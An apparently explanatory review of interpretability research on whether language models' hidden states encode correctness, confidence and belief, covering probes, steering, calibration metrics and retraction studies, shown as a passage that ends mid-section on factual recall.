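# What a language model knows and what it takes itself to know: evidence from its internal representations

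## What is the difference between knowing something and believing that one knows it?

A large language model is a neural network that picks up facts, such as capitals, authors and manufacturers, as it learns to predict text. People who use such a model also want it to recognize whether it knows a fact, so that it answers when it does and holds back when it does not. Knowing a fact and recognizing that one knows it are separate abilities. A person can know a name but doubt it, or be sure of a date that is ten years off, and language models make both kinds of mistake. Researchers therefore look for signs of each ability in the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

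### One question, four quantities

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers had also trained a small classifier to judge from the model's internal representations whether a proposed answer is right. It scored "Volvo Buses" highest at 0.465, followed by "Volvo" at 0.080, with "BMW" near the bottom at 0.024. Of the eight possible pairings of the two right answers with the four wrong ones, the output probabilities favoured the right answer in three and the classifier in all eight.

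We can separate four quantities when asking whether Gemma knows who makes the bus. *Correctness* is whether the answer matches the world, regardless of what happens inside the model. The answer "BMW" is incorrect. A *correctness signal* is anything in the model's internal numbers that predicts correctness. The classifier found one here, but such a signal could represent truth or only something that tends to accompany being right. *Internal confidence* is an internal signal that affects whether the model answers, hedges, abstains or reports being sure. The 0.761 is the probability that the model produces a certain string of words, not its internal confidence. *Stated confidence* is what the model replies when asked how sure it is.

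A model's stated confidence is behaviour that depends on how one asks for it, so there is good reason not to treat it as a direct readout of internal confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three barely correlated (0.25 at best). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in about 27% of those cases the model passed on the question when it had the choice. Larger models may well be more consistent.

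### Having a fact and being sure of it

A model can have a fact or lack it, and it can be confident or not, which makes four combinations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) drew a grid of known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *HACK*. They asked a model each question six times and counted the fact as present if all six answers were right and absent if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

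When a model has the fact and is confident, it is usually right, but not always. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct could name Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. But when the same question followed a chatty paragraph written as if by a child with a school project, the model answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

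A model can also know a fact but be uncertain of it. Llama-3.1-8B gave "polar bear" as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to "Arctic fox" after being instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. *HACK* calls this kind of error "hesitation" when the model's certainty is low. The example comes without a certainty score, so it only illustrates the type.

A model that lacks a fact may guess confidently or hedge. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, on which no model could reasonably hold a firm belief. A model that answers "even" and is sure of it has made what *HACK* calls an uninformed guess, while one that answers "even" with a probability near one half is hedging, as it should. Confident guesses cause problems in practice because they can be hard to detect.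 Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, points out that when a model lacks a fact and repeats the same fabrication every time, every uncertainty measure based only on the model's outputs misses the error.

Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the fact. In *HACK*, harmless changes to the prompt produced wrong answers to 3–14% of the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These figures are less firm than they look because they depend on how "certainty" and "having the fact" are defined. Certainty is measured from the output, such as the probability of the first word, and the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. One of the "certain" errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* had a probability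 of only 0.31. Whether a model has a fact also depends on the test. Gemma would almost surely fail the six-answer test on the Volvo B58, yet it has the fact perfectly according to the ranking used by Gekhman and colleagues.

The distinction determines how to remedy hallucination, the fluent production of falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training and grading that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. But teaching a model to hold back when it is unsure does not prevent the errors it makes when it is sure. The distinction also matters for finding out what a model knows, because neither a wrong answer nor a confident tone shows what the network knows. This is partly why it is hard to elicit latent knowledge, that is, to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

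### Inside the network

A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the list at each token. The list for a given token at a given layer is a *hidden state*, typically thousands of numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

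A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* is a fixed vector in that space along which some property may vary. A linear *probe* is a way to look for one. It takes a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is the direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of adjusting w and b until p is high for the cases labelled positive and low for the rest. The network itself stays as it was.

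Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on hidden states from about 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used about 200 other questions to choose the best layer and about 1,700 new ones to test the probe. The test needed new questions because each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. The same hidden states can be used to train probes for different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes one probe for whether the answer was correct and another for the confidence the model then stated.

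Even a good score on new questions can be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers to a question would disagree with each other. They also trained a classifier that used only counts of the words in the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. The early layers may have held little more than the question's wording. At their best layers, the probes did better than the classifier in all 11 tests, though choosing the best of 21 layers somewhat inflates a probe's score.

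*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a deeper limit, a disconnect between the probe and the model. The probe shows that someone outside the model can recover a property from the hidden states, but not that the later layers use it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output.

In *steering*, a researcher adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. This can provide evidence about causes, which a probe cannot. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight, then subtracted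 the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. All fifty answers were correct, so the vector could not just mark the difference between right and wrong. Adding it made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This doesn't prove that the vector means "confidence", since one vector can shift several properties at once.

Simhi and colleagues used steering in *HACK* to check their sorting of facts into those the model has and those it lacks. A steering vector adds no outside information about the question, so it should repair errors only where the model already has the fact. On one set of trivia questions, steering repaired 13–21% of the errors on facts that the model had, according to the six-answer test, and 5–7% of the errors on facts that it lacked. This gap supports the sorting, though the 5–7% suggests either that the test misses some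 facts the model has or that steering sometimes produces the right answer by chance.

Probes and steering vectors both start from a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for using many features, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "famous athlete", which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. They can also steer with the feature as with any other vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues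 (2026) date the use of SAEs on networks with billions of parameters to 2024. They say the method's failings include features that are never active and features that change from one training run to the next.

### Scoring a confidence signal

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right.

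*AUROC* measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Here, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

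*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. The answers given with 0.9 confidence were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and those given with 0.6 confidence were right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.2. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is 0.15 here and would be 0 if calibration were perfect.

A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. If we give all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, the ECE falls to zero but the AUROC drops to 0.5. The confidence is then perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers to trust. If we instead divide the original confidences by ten, the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order has not changed, but the ECE rises to about 0.53.

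In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model gave a probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was 0.093, against 0.044 for a probe on its hidden states. Ghosh and colleagues found stated confidence to be the better calibrated measure in a different comparison. On 842 questions, their models' verbal confidence, after adjustment to a probability scale, had a lower ECE than the agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). This was largely because verbal confidence stayed near the average accuracy, and it was only half as good at separating questions the models were likely to get right from those they were likely to get wrong. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

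### What would count as a belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the disagreement applies to neural networks too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes two views. On the first view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. The second also requires the system to contain an internal structure that represents what is believed.

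Recent evidence supports the behavioural view. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on cases such as a patient who might have kidney disease. They gave each model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the number inferred from some responses predicted the others well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

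Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to look inside language models instead, partly because they thought in 2024 that the models' behaviour was too limited to justify attributing beliefs to them. Smolin and Wilder's result weakens that reason, but there is still a case for looking inside, because studying a model's outputs cannot reveal knowledge that never reaches them, as with the Volvo bus.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. The *accuracy* standard requires that what one decodes be mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A representation can easily meet this standard by accident. A 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts, but fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

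*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high value, its negation should get a low one and a rephrasing should get the same value. Degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability, but only roughly, since *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence of this kind. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because other properties also have it, such as "most Westerners believe this sentence".

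*Uniformity* is the requirement that the same decoding method work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Without it, a probe trained on questions people can answer would not be a reliable guide to questions they can't. The early evidence was mixed. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

*Use* requires that the model draw on the representation when it works out what to write. Suppose the hidden states carry a trace of how often a name appeared in the training text. If the model is right more often about famous people than obscure ones, a probe for correctness will pick up that trace and score well above 0.5. But if no later layer uses the trace, erasing it leaves every output the same. A belief has to explain behaviour, and this trace explains none, so it fails the standard however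 accurately a probe decodes it.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the hidden states along their candidate direction, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. The test is harder outside such simple tasks, because what a system does with a belief depends on what it is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, though the two will write different things. Internal confidence affects behaviour by definition, since a signal that had no effect on answering, hedging or abstaining would not count as confidence. But a correctness signal can have a high AUROC without affecting behaviour.

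## Do a model's hidden states show whether its answer is right?

Researchers first applied probes for correctness to sentences written by people, such as "Paris is in France". They later applied them to models' own answers, which proved a harder test.

### From given statements to the model's own answers

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell fed true and false statements on six topics to two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They took hidden states from five layers between the middle and end of the network and trained a small neural network, or probe, on each layer to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the probe could not succeed just by learning one subject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe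 was 71% accurate, against 53% for asking the model directly after showing it five examples. The hidden states held some information about truth that the models' replies did not reflect, though Herrmann and Levinstein later showed that this kind of probe fails on negated sentences.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, mass-mean probing, subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, that is, along one such direction.

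*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way that learning to predict text could produce such a direction. In the training text, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can predict the next words better. The toy model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, but began to separate true from false only much later. The paper also reports supporting evidence from pretrained language models. A direction that arises this way would presumably mark whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised, which may be false in the case of a popular myth.

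Detecting whether a given statement is true is a different task from predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is true whichever model processes it, so a probe for statements has to detect whether the city fits the state. Whether Llama 3 8B will answer "Hartford" depends on the model, and a probe can predict this fairly well just by detecting that the question is easy. The errors also differ. A model often gives low probability to a falsehood that a researcher makes up, which makes the falsehood easy to detect, but it usually gives high probability to the wrong answers it produces itself.

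In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on answers that models wrote freely. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, common-sense reasoning, maths and film reviews. They graded each answer and trained a linear probe to predict the grade.

Orgad and colleagues' main finding is that a probe predicts correctness better from the hidden state at the *exact answer tokens*, the words that determine whether the answer is right. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", that word is "Hartford". Earlier studies usually used the last token of the reply or of the question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, switching to the exact answer tokens raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths problems. The signal was fairly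 strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the answer, then fell and recovered somewhat towards the end of the reply.

The probe also did better than measures based on the model's outputs, but not always by much. The best of these measures was the lowest score the model gave to any token in the exact answer. On TriviaQA, it reached 0.75 for Mistral, against 0.85 for the probe, and 0.79 for Llama 3 8B, against 0.83. Orgad and colleagues also asked each model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". This measure, *P(True)*, reached at most 0.74 on the trivia questions.

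The probes transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative. Even with this generous scoring, the probes rarely did better than the output scores alone. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as the three sets of factual questions or the three sets of common-sense questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one, but could not explain why a probe trained on TriviaQA also worked on maths problems.

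The probes were weakest on an important kind of error, wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Other probes could recognise questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84–0.90), but were much worse at recognising those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67). So the repeated fabrications that Chauhan described are not easy to identify from hidden states either.

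Even so, when Orgad and colleagues used the correctness probe to pick the best of the 30 samples, accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried. In some groups of trivia questions, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. The probe added little on questions the model mostly got right. So for some questions, the probe could use the hidden states to pick out the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

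### Predicting success from the question alone

Part of the signal is present before the model starts its answer. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments with Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.76, higher than the probe at the last token of the finished answer. The probe at the end of the question is applied before there is an answer to judge, so if the model answers a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, both attempts get the same score.

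Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied this advance signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They showed the model three solved examples and then a question, and saved the hidden state at the question's last token. The model then answered, always choosing the likeliest token, and the researchers graded the answer. Next they averaged the hidden states for the questions that the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The direction is the difference between the two averages, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new question with hidden state h is

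score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means that the hidden state lies on the "right" side of the midpoint. The method involves no further fitting, so a high AUROC cannot be due to a complicated classifier.

The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions only to choose the layer. Early layers did badly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. They then computed the direction from other TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to five new question sets: which country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, which country won an Olympic event, simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The AUROCs were as follows.

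| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
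| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

A probe like this might only detect that some questions sound harder than others. To check, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model, which had no information about the tested model's state. On TriviaQA itself, this classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models. On cities and birth years, the direction did better for all six. On simple sums, the classifier was at or below chance for most models, while the direction stayed near 0.8. This is fairly good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities, not just about the question's wording. The results for Olympic medals were less clear, as the direction scored lower than the classifier for Qwen and barely higher for Mistral.

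The researchers also asked the models beforehand how likely they were to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, this stated confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.64, well below the direction. But on simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored higher than the direction (0.91 against 0.84).

The failure on word problems is harder to interpret. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it as a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness, but the direction worked well on simple sums. Word problems also require a chain of steps, and the hidden states may contain less signal when the question ends because the model has not yet taken those steps. They still contained a usable signal along a different direction, since probes trained on word problems did reasonably well on other word problems. Using more TriviaQA questions did not help. About 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full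 set of 48,540, and the score on word problems stayed near chance throughout.

The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, with cities and birth years the main exception. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some directions reflect cues that are specific to one dataset and merely correlate with correct answers. Like Orgad and colleagues, they found that transfer works best between questions that require recalling facts.

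They also suggest that larger models have a stronger signal, but the evidence is weak. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model of its size, and it came fifth out of six on birth years. Probes need access to hidden states, so all of these experiments used open models, which were well behind the best models of 2026.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions scored even lower than those the model attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore propose that the direction also represents confidence, and that a model admits ignorance only when its confidence is very low. The result is suggestive but has two weaknesses. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so these replies helped determine where its low end lay. They also did not steer the model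 along the direction, so we don't know whether a low score makes a model abstain or just tends to accompany abstention.

Another possibility is that the score partly reflects how well the model knows the person. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, who was born in 1882. A familiar subject can also lead the model to a wrong answer based on real associations.

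### What a probe adds to asking the model

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, returned to judging given answers and studied the shape of the signal. Most of their experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with human-written right and wrong answers. They call the signal "confidence", but "correctness signal" is the better term because they trained their probes on whether the answer was right.

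The hidden states in these models have up to several thousand dimensions. Cho and colleagues reduced them to a handful, choosing the directions that varied most closely with the right/wrong labels, and tested how well a linear classifier did with different numbers of dimensions. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.86 with one dimension, peaked at 0.90 with four or five, and fell to 0.85 with 32. The peaks lay between three and eight dimensions for the nine models in the paper's first version, and between two and eight for the eleven in the current version. The exact number is not very reliable, because it varied from 2 to 12 across four datasets on Qwen2-7B and depends on the amount of training data. Performance drops after the peak because extra dimensions let the classifier fit chance patterns. The firmer result is that one dimension is enough for most of the classifier's performance and a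 few more improve it slightly.

A very simple rule was enough to use the signal. Let x be the reduced hidden state of an answer, c the average for right answers and i the average for wrong ones. The score is

e^(−‖x − c‖) / (e^(−‖x − c‖) + e^(−‖x − i‖)),

which is above one half when x lies closer to c than to i. On Qwen2-7B this *centroid distance* rule had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.910 for a trained linear classifier. Using two or three averages for each class instead of one made it slightly worse. Right and wrong answers therefore seem to form two overlapping clouds of roughly the same shape, one shifted relative to the other. Even so, the rule requires labelled examples. With 10 labels it scored 0.64 on Qwen2-7B, with 100 it scored 0.87 and with 400 it scored 0.91.

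Cho and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction while a model answered TruthfulQA questions it had not been trained on. In the first version of the paper, the error rate was 56% without steering, 63% with the strongest push in the "wrong" direction, and 52% with the strongest push in the "right" one. That is a range of 10.9 percentage points, which the current version gives as 9.1. Random directions changed the error rate by less than 2 points on average, which was indistinguishable from no effect. So the probe's direction does influence what the model writes, but steering toward "right" lowered the error rate by only about 4 points, and more than half of the answers were still wrong.

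The two versions differ most on how much the probe adds to the model's outputs. The first version reported AUROCs on TruthfulQA of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for measures based on outputs, and concluded that the correctness signal exists inside the model but does not appear in what it writes. In the current version, Cho and colleagues compared centroid distance with P(True) on Qwen2-7B across four datasets, using the same prompt. The gap was again large on TruthfulQA, where P(True) scored 0.48 and centroid distance 0.93. On the other three datasets, which contain more ordinary questions, the scores differed by at most 0.03. P(True) scored 0.95 against 0.97 on science questions and 0.93 against 0.96 on claims to be fact-checked, and was slightly ahead on common-sense questions, with 0.93 against 0.91.

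This narrows a general claim about language models to one kind of question. TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because people often get them wrong, and a model trained on human text tends to rate the popular mistake as correct, so its own judgement of an answer is a poor guide. On questions without a popular misconception, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer is right works about as well as reading its hidden states. The comparison covers only one model, and P(True) is sensitive to how it is measured. The first version gave 0.64 for the same model on TruthfulQA, not 0.48.

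Even on TruthfulQA, the probe's advantage depended on training with labelled answers from that dataset, whereas P(True) requires no training. When Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on Qwen2-7B's full hidden states for TruthfulQA to other datasets, it scored 0.50 on science questions and 0.47 on common-sense ones, no better than guessing. Reducing the hidden states to five dimensions before training the probe raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.61, still far below the 0.95 and 0.93 that P(True) reached. Someone without labelled examples of the questions at hand would do better to use P(True).

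The probe could also have learned to recognize popular myths. Cho and colleagues tested for some such shortcuts. A classifier given only an answer's length scored 0.54, and the probe still scored 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions. But a paraphrased myth keeps its content, so the probe could still recognize it, and in some tests classifiers given only an answer's text do as well as probes.

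### Truth, or what the model takes to be true

All the answers that Cho and colleagues used came from the datasets. A probe trained on such answers might detect either whether an answer is right or whether the model currently treats it as right. The two usually coincide. To tell them apart, we need wrong answers that the model treats as right, preferably ones it could recognise as wrong in other circumstances.

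Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected such answers to study *retraction*, in which a model gives a wrong answer and immediately takes it back without being asked. They used two kinds of questions that models often get wrong. Wikidata questions set two conditions, as in "Name a politician who was born in New York City". Celebrity questions ask for the famous child of a little-known parent.

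If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York, Yang and Jia would ask it separately where she was born and what her profession is. If its replies conflicted with the original question, they kept the example, because the model evidently had the knowledge to reject its own answer. They also collected correct answers for which the model got every checking question right. They then gave the model each question again with its answer already filled in and let it continue writing.

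The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them on Wikidata and 15% on Celebrity. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B retracted 11% and 13% on Wikidata, and 3% or less on Celebrity. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% on Wikidata. The answers that models did retract were usually wrong.

These rates depend heavily on the format as well as on the model. Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing right after the name in 74% of the Wikidata cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make it continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers. Compared with the original prompt, asking "Can you name...?" raised the rate to 46%, and "Just name one" cut it to 6%. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to correct a mistake.

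A model can let a wrong answer stand even when it has the knowledge to reject it. Its hidden states might represent the answer as wrong, or they might represent it as right at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to questions from three other datasets. Half of the answers were right, and half were wrong answers supplied by GPT-4-turbo. The training did not involve retraction. They then applied the probes to the hidden states just after the answers in their own test.

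The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but considerably better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The model tended to retract answers with low probe scores, which marked them as likely wrong. This pattern held for all three smaller models on Wikidata and, less strongly, for the 70-billion-parameter one. Yang and Jia conclude that these probes track the model's momentary *belief* about its answer, which can contradict both the facts and how the same model responds when asked separately.

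This conclusion is plausible because the probes predicted retraction, and a probe that had picked up only noise would not predict behaviour it had never been trained on. The poor separation of right from wrong answers would not be enough on its own, since probes often transfer badly and these might simply have failed on unfamiliar questions. The model was also not merely taking back answers it was unsure of. Yang and Jia tried three measures of uncertainty on Llama-3.1-8B, based on the token probabilities of the answer and on agreement among five samples, and none predicted retraction with an AUROC above 0.53.

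Steering gave stronger evidence. Using the probes' training data, Yang and Jia computed the average hidden state of right answers minus that of wrong answers. They then added or subtracted this difference only at the last token of the model's answer. Subtracting it, which should make the model represent the answer as wrong, led all three smaller models to retract over 70% of answers. Adding it brought retraction close to zero. On Wikidata, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers without steering, 93% when the difference was subtracted, and less than 1% when it was added.

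Steering did not make the model better at finding its mistakes. About half of the answers in the Wikidata test were right, and the reported precision implies that Llama-3.1-8B also retracted about 87% of these correct answers. We would expect this if the direction controls whether the model retracts an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. Such a signal fits the definition of internal confidence, even though the researchers found it by training on correctness.

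Yang and Jia traced the effect to two changes. First, subtracting the vector made the models keep writing after the name, often adding a birthplace or profession that exposed the mistake. For Llama-3.1-8B on Wikidata, the share of replies that stopped at the name fell from 74% to almost zero. Second, it changed the information that later tokens receive from the answer through *attention*, which moves information between tokens. With "is" after the name, Yang and Jia copied only this information from a steered run of the model into an unsteered one. On Wikidata, this reproduced the full effect, and the model retracted 98% of wrong answers. Copying how strongly the model attended to the answer had hardly any effect.

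They also tried the same vector on maths, with weaker results. They took 188 word problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong, found the first mistaken token in each solution, and steered at that token and the nine before it. Subtracting the vector led to the right final answer in 38% of cases. But adding it, which should have made the model stick to its mistake, also led to the right answer in 18%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come simply from disturbing the calculation.

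Training can bring the model's belief closer to the facts. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". On new Wikidata questions, it then retracted 85% of its wrong answers, and 78% of the answers it retracted were wrong. Without retraining, the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, and the original steering vector still controlled retraction. The fine-tuning seems to have changed which answers the model believes are right more than how it acts on those beliefs.

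A further experiment complicates the choice between the two explanations for why models let wrong answers stand. Yang and Jia trained another probe directly on right and wrong answers from their own test domain, and it classified new ones with 82% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. So the hidden states differed to some degree between right and wrong answers, even where the belief probes failed to separate them. However, the models gave too few right answers, so the researchers added reference answers that the model had not produced, and the probe may have learned to tell those apart from the model's own. Steering with either a correctness vector or the belief vector also made Llama-3.1-8B retract wrong answers. The correctness vector, built from right and wrong answers on Wikidata, led it to retract 79% of its wrong answers on Wikidata and 56% on Celebrity. The belief vector, built from unrelated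 questions, raised those figures to 93% and 77%.

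## How does a model register that it recognises a name?

The probes described so far read hidden states at the end of a question or inside an answer. Many questions are about a named person or thing, and the hidden state at the name also carries information about whether the model knows it. Researchers have found one feature that is active at "Michael Jordan" and another that is active at the misspelled "Michael Joordan". We call this information a *familiarity signal* because it concerns the subject of a question, not the particular fact being asked for. Knowing how a model retrieves a fact about a name helps explain what this signal might do.

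### The route from a name to a fact

The attention in each layer has several *heads*, which can each pick out something different. The rest of the layer, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's hidden state separately.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) showed that GPT-2 XL's recall of facts depends heavily on the last token of the subject's name. The researchers disturbed the model's input, then restored single hidden states from a normal run to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring states just before the prediction helped, as expected, but so did restoring them at the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 percentage points of the answer's probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

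To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the subject, Beats Music, with the relation of being owned. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J do this, using about 1,200 sentences per model that the model completed correctly. They found three steps:

1. The early layers, mainly their MLPs, add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
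2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

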